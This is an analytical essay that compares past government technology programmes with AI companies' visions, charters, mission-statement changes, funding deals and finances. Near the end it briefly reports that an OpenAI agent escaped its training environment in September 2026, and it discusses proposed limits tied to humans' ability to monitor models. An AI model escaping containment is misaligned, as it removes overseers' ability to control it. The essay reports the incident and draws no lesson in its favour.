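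For such countries a breeder is a kind of insurance. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance of one day losing its uranium imports, which would cost its economy $200 billion, and expects breeders to prevent half of that loss. A breeder programme is then worth up to $10 billion to it, even though the programme will probably never be needed. The United States had its own uranium mines and a friendly supplier in Canada, so the same insurance was worth much less there.

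## Did nanotechnology and genomics pay for the study of their risks?

Milton Shaw had to fund both the breeder reactor and the safety of existing reactors from one budget, and the breeder took priority over safety. The officials who later launched American programmes in nanotechnology and genomics promised to fund research on possible harms alongside the science. Congress guaranteed the genome programme's ethics research a share of the budget, but nanotechnology's safety research had to compete for money with the programme's other work.

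### Drexler's machines and the official programme

Eric Drexler, an engineer who had worked on O'Neill's space colonies as a student, described a future of molecular machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would build things by placing reactive molecules in precise positions. In time they could make almost anything cheaply and repair the human body cell by cell. They could also copy themselves, and Drexler warned that runaway copies might consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray groups O'Neill and Drexler as people who did the engineering calculations for a distant future and then sought public support for it.

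Federal officials used the word "nanotechnology" more modestly, to mean any control of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In *Nanotechnology*, Maynard (2006) traces their programme to informal meetings between staff of several agencies in 1996. President Clinton launched it as the National Nanotechnology Initiative in his 2000 budget request, and Congress had appropriated about $20.9 billion for it by 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

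The initiative came with its own far-reaching promises. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists materials ten times stronger than steel and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who was having chemotherapy, told a House committee in 1999 that he expected nanoscale drugs to replace such treatment within about twenty years.

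Hardly any of the money went to assemblers. A 2003 House bill would have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final law instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practised. Drexler's supporters suspected that officials and companies wanted to keep the idea of grey goo from the public. That is plausible, since the computer scientist Bill Joy had published a widely read warning about self-replicating machines within months of Clinton's announcement. But most chemists also doubted that assemblers would work, which may also explain why they received so little funding.

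Smalley set out their doubts in a 2001 article. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a chemical reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied, in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, that his design had no such fingers and would position whole molecules, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler proposed machinery that guided molecules together without water. Smalley did not believe that pushing molecules together would produce the right reaction, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

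Smalley's first objection was to a machine Drexler hadn't proposed. His question about the chemistry was fair, and Drexler could answer it with calculations but not with an experiment. In 2006 a National Research Council panel concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do, and recommended funding experiments.

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but he was excluded from the official programme and the funding went to other people. Even without him, the programme's promoters presented nanomachines and connections between brains as a certain future, according to *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022). European officials were uneasy about these claims, but they funded nanotechnology anyway to stay competitive.

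### A safety budget with seven sizes

The near-term concern was toxicity rather than grey goo. Some nanoparticles can reach parts of the body that larger particles cannot, and may be more toxic for the same weight. Maynard cites an experiment in which rats died within half an hour of exposure to an amount that would have counted as a safe daily dose in a more conventional form. Nobody planned to sell those particles, and in 2006 he knew of no well-documented case of illness from engineered nanomaterials. But companies were already selling more than 275 products that they said used nanotechnology, and about a third of those were meant to be eaten or put on the skin.

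Maynard, a former government scientist, was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington. He wanted to know how much the government spent on studying nanotechnology's risks, but estimates differed widely depending on who made them.

| Who counted | What they counted | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initiative | First estimate | Yearly | $100 million |
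| The initiative | Stricter definition | 2006 | $38.5 million |
| Maynard | Work with any relevance to risk | 2005 | $30.6 million |
| Maynard | Highly relevant work | 2005 | $10.8 million |
| The initiative | Later recount | 2006 | $68 million |
| Maynard | Highly relevant work | 2006 | $13 million |
| GAO | Work mainly about risk, at five agencies | 2006 | $30.5 million |

The last three figures imply that safety received 1% to 5% of a budget of about $1.3 billion. The recount comes from *U.S. nanotechnology risk research funding* (Maynard, 2008). Maynard's own figure for 2006 comes from his testimony to Congress, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008). He also testified that European countries had spent $24 million on highly relevant work in 2006. Clayton Teague, who directed the initiative's coordinating office, defended the official count in Physics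 Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy money*, saying that the government had funded risk research since 2001 and that the amount had grown steadily.

GAO's auditors reviewed the 119 projects that five agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 and judged that 22 of them, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million total, were mainly about something else. So the official figure was too high, as Maynard had said, but by GAO's test it was far from three times too high. Maynard's test was narrower because he counted only work that dealt specifically with the risks of engineered nanomaterials. GAO also found relevant work that the official count left out, such as the Food and Drug Administration's research on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin.

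Maynard also objected to the choice of research questions. He found 24 projects on the lungs and none on the digestive system, although companies were already selling food supplements that they said contained nanomaterials.

### How relabelling enlarges a category

Suppose an agency spends $100 million on nanotechnology, including $3 million on toxicity tests and $2 million on filters for polluted water. If it abolishes its environmental clean-up category and counts the filters as safety spending, its safety share rises from 3% to 5%, even though it funds no new toxicity tests.

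In 2005 the initiative adopted a new scheme, which dropped the category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment and added one for research on risks. According to GAO, managers then filed work on water filters, soil clean-up and gas sensors under safety because they had no closer category. That looks more like bad form design than deceit, but it inflated the safety total just as deceit would have. Anyone who counts AI safety work faces a similar problem.

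The growth that followed was probably real and not a result of relabelling. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reports that official safety spending rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5% of the total. The auditors doubted 18% of the projects in 2010, about the same proportion as in 2006. Excluding the doubtful projects from both years, spending still more than doubled after inflation.

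Safety would probably have received a small share of the money even if no one had promised a new industrial revolution, because most of the money went to agencies with other missions. The initiative had no money of its own and could not tell agencies what to fund, so the 3% that went to safety was the result of many separate decisions. In 2006 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent all its nanotechnology money on risks, and the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82%, but both had small budgets. The National Science Foundation, whose job is to advance science in general, spent 6%.

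Maynard asked Congress in 2008 to reserve at least 10% of federal nanotechnology funding for safety, but Congress never set a minimum, which left the research exposed to cuts. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026), the nearest current category, "responsible development", received $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4% of the total. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $15.5 million, or 1.1%. It proposed cutting the whole initiative by about a third from the 2025 level and responsible development by about two thirds, while raising the military's share of the money. General budget cuts and a preference for defence explain this pattern much better than a long-term vision does.

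### The genome project's guaranteed share

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, at a planned cost of $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy paid for the American part. When scientists announced a draft in June 2000, President Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Scientists finished the sequence ahead of schedule, but treatments have come much more slowly, and the genetics of many common diseases turned out to be more complicated than the speeches had implied.

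Critics of the genome project objected from the start that it would take money from other needs. The historian Evelyn Fox Keller recounts that someone asked Daniel Koshland, the editor of *Science*, why the money should not go to homeless people. He replied that they would benefit more than anyone from human genetics, because many of them were ill. His answer used a present need to argue for a distant benefit. Some biologists worried that such a large project would use up money for ordinary research grants. But it took only about 1% of NIH's budget in its early years, so it cannot have caused much of the shortage they complained about.

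James Watson, who led the NIH's genome programme, announced in 1988 that he would set aside money for research on ethical, legal and social issues. The share began at 3%, and in 1993 Congress required the NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome budget this way. On a budget of $3 billion, 3% to 5% would come to $90 million to $150 million, far more than anyone had spent before on the ethics of a science.

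### What the ethics money produced

The researchers studied how clinics should offer tests for conditions such as cystic fibrosis, how patients understood the results, and what insurers and employers might do with them. In 1995 a working group that the programme supported joined breast cancer campaigners in recommending that health insurers be barred from using genetic information to refuse cover or set prices. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill against genetic discrimination the same year.

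Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act thirteen years later, in 2008. It covers health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. The ethics programme deserves some of the credit, because its researchers had supplied evidence and definitions that legislators could use. But patient groups lobbied for the law throughout, and a scandal also helped in 2001, when federal officials took a railway company to court for secretly running genetic tests on employees with wrist injuries. Congress might still have passed a law without the programme, though perhaps a later or worse one.

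Critics often say that the ethicists could study the consequences of the science but had little say over it. They depended on the agencies whose work they were examining, and a congressional committee complained in 1992 that their findings had no clear route into policy. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in 1996 and later recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done. Watson liked to provoke people and may not have meant it, but the structure he created would have suited that aim.

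Ethical concerns did change the laboratory work at least once. In 1996 the two agencies told sequencing centres to replace much of the DNA they were using with samples from donors who had given proper consent and whose identities were better protected. This changed how scientists did the project, but nobody seriously considered stopping it or changing its pace.

### A vision that largely came true

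J. C. R. Licklider's work is a good reason not to treat grand promises as a warning sign, even though most of the visions so far have disappointed someone. Licklider, a psychologist, argued in 1960 that people and computers would think together as partners. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and the next year he wrote a memo to the researchers he funded, jokingly addressing them as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". In 1968 he and Robert Taylor predicted that people would form online communities based on shared interests instead of a shared location.

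They were right about that, though they also thought the network might end unemployment for good. Licklider's money built up the university groups that later made the network work, so his vision clearly affected budgets. But the ARPANET itself was funded for a more ordinary reason. Taylor, who by then held Licklider's old job, was tired of needing a separate terminal for each distant computer, and pointed out that researchers could share expensive machines instead of each asking for their own. By his account, ARPA's director gave him $1 million after a conversation of about twenty minutes in 1966. The first computers exchanged messages in 1969.

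A sceptic who refused to fund any grand vision would have rightly rejected the space colonies but also turned down the ARPANET. It is just as easy to trust such visions too much, because people remember successes like Licklider's. The size of the initial stake and the wait for results are probably more useful guides. ARPA risked a small sum, found out within three years whether the first step worked, and got something its researchers could use straight away. The breeder's supporters asked for billions and decades before anyone would benefit.

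Even in this success, security was a neglected near-term concern. The engineer Willis Ware warned in 1967 that networked computers would be hard to secure. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that the ARPANET's designers begged not to have a security requirement added, because the first step of the project was already difficult. There is no sign that Licklider's vision made them care less about security.

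### The past programmes compared

| Programme | The vision | Who paid, and the main rival explanation | Near-term concern | Evidence for displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Settlements beyond Earth, reached by routine flights | US government; rivalry with the Soviet Union | Poverty; astronauts' safety | Weak for poverty; suggestive for safety, where schedule pressure grew as safety staff shrank |
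| Nuclear | Breeder reactors that supply energy for centuries | Atomic Energy Commission; fear of a uranium shortage | Safety of ordinary reactors | Strongest of the five: one official cut safety research to make room for the breeder, though general budget cuts also mattered |
| Nanotechnology | Molecular machines, then a new industrial revolution | US federal agencies; economic competition | Toxic nanoparticles | Weak: the safety share was small, but nobody has shown that the vision took money from it |
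| Genomics | An end to most diseases | NIH and the Department of Energy; scientific ambition and the search for new missions | Discrimination and privacy; other biology | Very weak: the project brought new money to the ethics research |
| Computer networks | People thinking and meeting through linked computers | ARPA; the cost of separate machines | Computer security | Weak: designers put security off, mainly to get the network working |

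## What futures do AI developers say they are working towards?

Governments paid for all five of these earlier programmes. Private companies now train the most capable AI models, and their leaders write the best-known accounts of the future those models will bring. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all say they want advanced AI to benefit everyone, but they disagree about what could go wrong and have promised different responses.

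### Four companies' aims

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that developers would race each other in the last stage before AGI and leave no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

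OpenAI would give up a great deal by keeping this promise, but it decides when the promise applies. Its managers would have to conclude that a competitor was careful, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. If two companies each believe they lead by a few months, neither has to stop.

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter's promise as a safeguard, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns meant to remove the temptation to take catastrophic risks for profit. OpenAI has since removed the cap. The Charter was still online in June 2026, but Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but such cooperation would not require OpenAI to give way to anyone.

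Anthropic's vision is closer to a warning. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says it expects AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and is not confident that this will go well. It concedes that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so".

Anthropic plans for three scenarios. If AI safety turns out to be easy, the company expects to speed up AI's benefits and work on nearer-term harms. If safety is hard but achievable, it will look for safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with others. If safety is impossible, its job is to gather the evidence and warn the world, so that it can prevent the development of dangerous AI.

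DeepMind's founders used to say they planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google DeepMind's more recent mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, is less grand, though its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still talks about ending disease.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described a future in a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence" in which everyone has a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He also expected devices such as smart glasses to become people's main computers. Meta sells smart glasses and would benefit if this happened.

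### Which promises bind the companies?

Most of these statements have little legal force. A member of the public cannot sue Meta for failing to deliver personal superintelligence, and nobody has an obvious way to make OpenAI keep its Charter commitment to help a competitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's founding documents, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is loose because directors can defend almost any decision as a balance between the two. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, and those shareholders often have the most to gain from profit.

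OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has to describe its mission on its yearly tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether the organisation still deserves its exemption. He compared the returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
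| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI would now build safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Added that its AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, on ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last change attracted the most criticism because it removed both the word "safely" and the language about being free from the need to make a financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, sees it as a signal that profit now comes before safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI responds that only the wording changed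 and that its goal is still to benefit humanity.

OpenAI has a reasonable case on "safely". The new sentence is nearly the same as the one in its Charter since 2018, where safety comes in the line after the mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also partly addressed Ebrahim's concern when they cleared the company's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

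The removal of the words about financial return is harder to explain as a stylistic edit. In late 2024 OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new funding, which would turn into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure without a cap on profits. Investors' demands explain the removal much better than a change in the vision, which hardly changed.

### The two essays of 2024

Leaders say more about the future in essays than in mission statements. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, and Amodei followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long. Barkett read the two closely and found the same four rhetorical moves in both.

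One rhetorical move in AI developers' visions of the future has been called self-exemption, in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts cures for most cancers and most mental illness. Altman's version is to say once that the story will not be entirely positive, then return to how tremendous the benefits will be.

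"Teleological naturalization" means presenting the result of particular people's choices as the next step in history. Altman describes history as moving from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the Intelligence Age, and sums up decades of disputed research and heavy investment as "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get it there sooner.

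Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for admitting a risk without letting it change the conclusion. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the slowness of physical experiments, but still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

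Finally, "implicit indispensability" means making the company seem necessary without mentioning its business. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors, and in both "we" can mean either humanity or the company. Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay, but a reader who wants the future he describes may still conclude that a company like Anthropic has to build it.

Barkett's examples are well chosen, but some support his argument less than others. Amodei qualifies his claim about democracy in the same passage, calling it a statistical tendency if not an inevitability. Self-exemption is also hard to test, because Barkett counts Amodei's modesty as part of the grandiosity and would have counted an immodest essay as grandiose too. He does suggest checking whether the modest opening narrows the claims that follow, and he is probably right that it doesn't.

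Barkett attributes the similarity partly to both companies being private developers of a technology with enormous stakes and few rules. But Lewis Strauss, a public official, did much the same when he disowned predictions in his "too cheap to meter" speech. People who promote a large technology may therefore tend to exempt themselves in this way.

Barkett's study of two essays is not conclusive. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity between them, and suggests applying the same analysis to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. He also did not study the essays' readers, and investors may have relied more on sales figures than on the essays.

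### The argument for building at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic both believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and both build it. Their main justification has three premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not careful developers take part.
2. Careful developers can do more to make it safe from the frontier than from anywhere else.
3. Their participation does not speed up the race by enough to cancel that benefit.

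Anthropic argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes this passage and mocks it, pointing to the company's military work. OpenAI's Charter similarly says that the company must be at the cutting edge because advocating policy and safety would not be enough.

The best evidence that somebody will build powerful AI, even if a given developer does not, is that AI improves fairly predictably when developers train larger models on more data. Anyone with enough money can do this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from a world in which a sizeable number of actors can build powerful AI.

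That makes it likely that someone will build powerful AI, but it is much weaker evidence about when. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked out these "scaling laws" in 2019, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Other researchers would probably have found the recipe eventually. Still, some of the people who now expect powerful AI to arrive soon did much to bring it closer.

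If five companies each build AI because the other four will, each is right that stopping alone would achieve little. All five could stop together, but they would need an agreement they could trust, and perhaps one between governments. Amodei considers a halt or pause hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), although he wants developers to slow down.

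Breeder reactors once seemed necessary too, which is some reason to doubt that AI development is inevitable. But restraint had little to do with their decline, and AI already has paying customers.

Anthropic argues that being at the frontier helps safety research because some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and only large models can provide convincing evidence of how dangerous large models are. These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but weaker reasons for starting a company that sells them, since governments could require existing developers to give outside researchers access. Anthropic answers that someone also has to build the latest safety research into real products quickly, which outsiders cannot do.

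Anthropic's influence over other developers is harder to establish. In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the company's core views, Matuschak complains that the company never explains why competitors would pay attention to its safety research. He also finds no discussion of incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster.

There is at least one sign of influence. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published sensitive measurements of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), where he also called for shared safety measures and linked to Amodei's September essay on slowing down. He probably would not have linked to such an essay by the head of a small research institute. But by then OpenAI had experienced frightening incidents of its own, which may have mattered more.

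Matuschak's complaint about incentives is most serious in Anthropic's worst scenario, where AI safety is impossible. Anthropic would have to announce that its main product should not exist and persuade others to stop too. The company warns that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. People whose salaries and shares depend on missing those signs are poorly placed to notice them, even if they are sincere.

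A developer could be careful, make the field more careful and still leave the world less safe if its participation speeds up the race. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose powerful AI would arrive with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careful developer at the frontier would cut that risk by a tenth, to 9%. Suppose too that each year of safety research before AI arrives also cuts the risk by a tenth. If the developer's participation brings AI forward by a year, the loss of that year's research cancels the benefit and the risk is 10% again. If it brings AI forward by two years, the risk rises to about 11%.

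Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable. It had also trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then began offering it to the public when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That reasoning made sense for a company close behind its competitors, but it no longer applies once the company trains some of the most capable models itself, because each release may then raise the level of the best available models and give other developers a reason to hurry.

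Anthropic replies that too much caution also has drawbacks. If the most careful developers stay far behind, they study outdated systems and their research slows down. Amodei adds that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Even if Amodei is right, his point supports the second premise but does not address the third.

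The third premise is therefore the weakest. The argument also gives any developer that considers itself more careful than the rest a reason to join. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which had already used this reasoning, to start another company at the frontier.

### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement in which OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The company argues that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what its makers intend, could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

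OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. A model that gives the piece that actually comes next a probability of one in four on average has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

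Perplexity is simple, but it may be a poor measure for setting AI safety limits. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different developers' scores are not directly comparable. The article also reports that OpenAI's score, on a logarithmic scale, fell from about 0.99 for the 2022 model GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If that drop of roughly 0.2 covers about four years of progress, a limit that is off by 0.02 could let through several months of it. Developers can also add skills in later training that perplexity does not capture. Finally, perplexity compares models with one another, but OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, who have been worse than language models at predicting text for years.

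Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Constantin adds that OpenAI leaves society to decide how much smarter than people superintelligence should be, without naming a body that could make that decision.

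The change from earlier promises is still considerable. In 2024 Altman gave the risks one sentence. In April 2026 he promised a world of flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", and said OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power because it believed in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described those principles as also serving to justify the company's business decisions. Altman did not suggest in either the 2024 or the April 2026 text that there could be too much intelligence. By November he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

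OpenAI still aims for abundance, however. It considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and it presents both the building and the limits as ways to empower people. Altman had already written in April that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. Pachocki had also used the phrase about staying in control of the future in September, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reported.

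Near-term events may explain the timing better than a new view of the distant future. In September one of OpenAI's agents, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position has a commercial reason to want shared limits, because they would slow its competitors too. It also has a safety reason, because its own caution does less good if competitors race ahead.

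OpenAI's Charter and its new statement are both attempts to stop a race as developers get close to AGI. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that it alone would stop competing if another careful project was about to reach AGI first. In the 2026 statement, it instead proposes that every frontier developer accept the same limits, so that none of them has to fall behind.

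## Do these visions explain how AI development is funded?

AI developers now have so many paying customers that it is hard to tell whether an investor wants to bring about a particular future or simply expects higher sales next year. The early years provide better evidence, because OpenAI sold nothing for more than four years after its launch in December 2015.

### Money before there was a product

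OpenAI's founders announced pledges totaling $1 billion from Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and several others. Most of the money never arrived. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

Competition mattered even at this charitable stage. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Later that year Musk argued for announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Both emails became public during Musk's later dispute with OpenAI. The founders feared both a bad future and the company they expected to bring it about, so their vision is hard to separate from the rivalry.

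The clearest case of a long-term vision attracting funding is the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, made to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI and expected no profit, and its director joined OpenAI's board. It also supported malaria charities, and at the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill use for bednets, $30 million would have saved about 7,500 people. This does not necessarily mean that the grant reduced malaria funding, because the couple who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money still had billions of dollars left to give.

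By then OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions for computing, far more than donors were offering, and they discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted majority ownership. In OpenAI's account, which it published while fighting him in court, he said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. He left the board in 2018.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. But the cap left plenty of room for an ordinary profit motive. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so ignoring the delay, a 1% chance of reaching the cap was enough to break even on average.

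Anthropic's founders told Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* that they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led the company's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, led the next one, of $580 million, a few months before his business collapsed. Both investors had worried about AI for years, and they invested before the company had a product. Their vision of AI's future probably explains why they in particular invested, although they also received shares.

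Anthropic soon needed investors who did not share those worries. Centralpointnews' *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* describes a 2023 investor pitch that TechCrunch obtained. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. It expected such models to begin automating large parts of the economy, and believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch.

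The forecast that an AI developer could gain a lead nobody can close could attract even investors who did not care about the fate of humanity, because such a lead would be worth a great deal of money. No developer has gained such a lead so far. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

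Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and the two companies wrote the vision of AGI into their contract. Microsoft gained rights to OpenAI's technology, except AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

Microsoft may have thought it was giving up very little by agreeing to the clause. If its managers saw a 2% chance of AGI during the contract, they could expect that the clause would probably never apply. The clause mattered more once OpenAI had a popular product and Microsoft had committed billions more.

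The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition has little to do with intelligence. A system could meet it by selling enough advertising, while one that matched people at most intellectual work might fail to meet it if competitors offered a similar system for free.

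Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end if the panel confirmed the claim.

The clause therefore gave OpenAI less power as AGI came to seem nearer. Microsoft accepted the vision when doing so seemed to carry little risk, then bargained for protection once the vision threatened its income. An investor that cared mainly about profit would probably behave this way, but a company that sincerely expected AGI would also want to secure access to it.

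### SpaceX and the customers for its data centres

Anyone who bought shares in SpaceX's 2026 public offering out of enthusiasm for Mars was also paying for AI data centres on Earth. Musk's share award has a condition that a million people live on Mars, but AI accounted for 61% of the company's $20.7 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI only in February 2026, four months before the offering, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once SpaceX had sold some additional shares.

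SpaceX estimates a $28.5 trillion market, which makes its profits sound almost as unlimited as its mission. For such market data, it draws on its managers' own estimates and 41 outside documents. One of these is an article about the benefits of data centres in space by the chief executive of Starcloud, which wants to build them, so SpaceX is relying partly on the promises of another company in the same business.

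SpaceX's income from AI is much more concrete. According to the investment firm InterCapital, SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its Colossus data centres, and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic as expecting to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which should be in December 2026. That comes to about $37 billion a year, roughly 1.8 times SpaceX's capital expenditure in 2025.

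Profit explains this deal much more easily than the vision does. If Musk thought humanity's future depended on his own AI models, he would have a strong reason to keep the chips for them. Instead, he is renting the chips to a direct competitor. His defenders can reply that the rent will help pay for Starship, but they could say the same of any profitable business.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it on 2 November and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) called the offering the biggest stock market listing on record. The Tech Portal puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion from a private sale of shares to six technology companies.

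| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | Over $8 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $42 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

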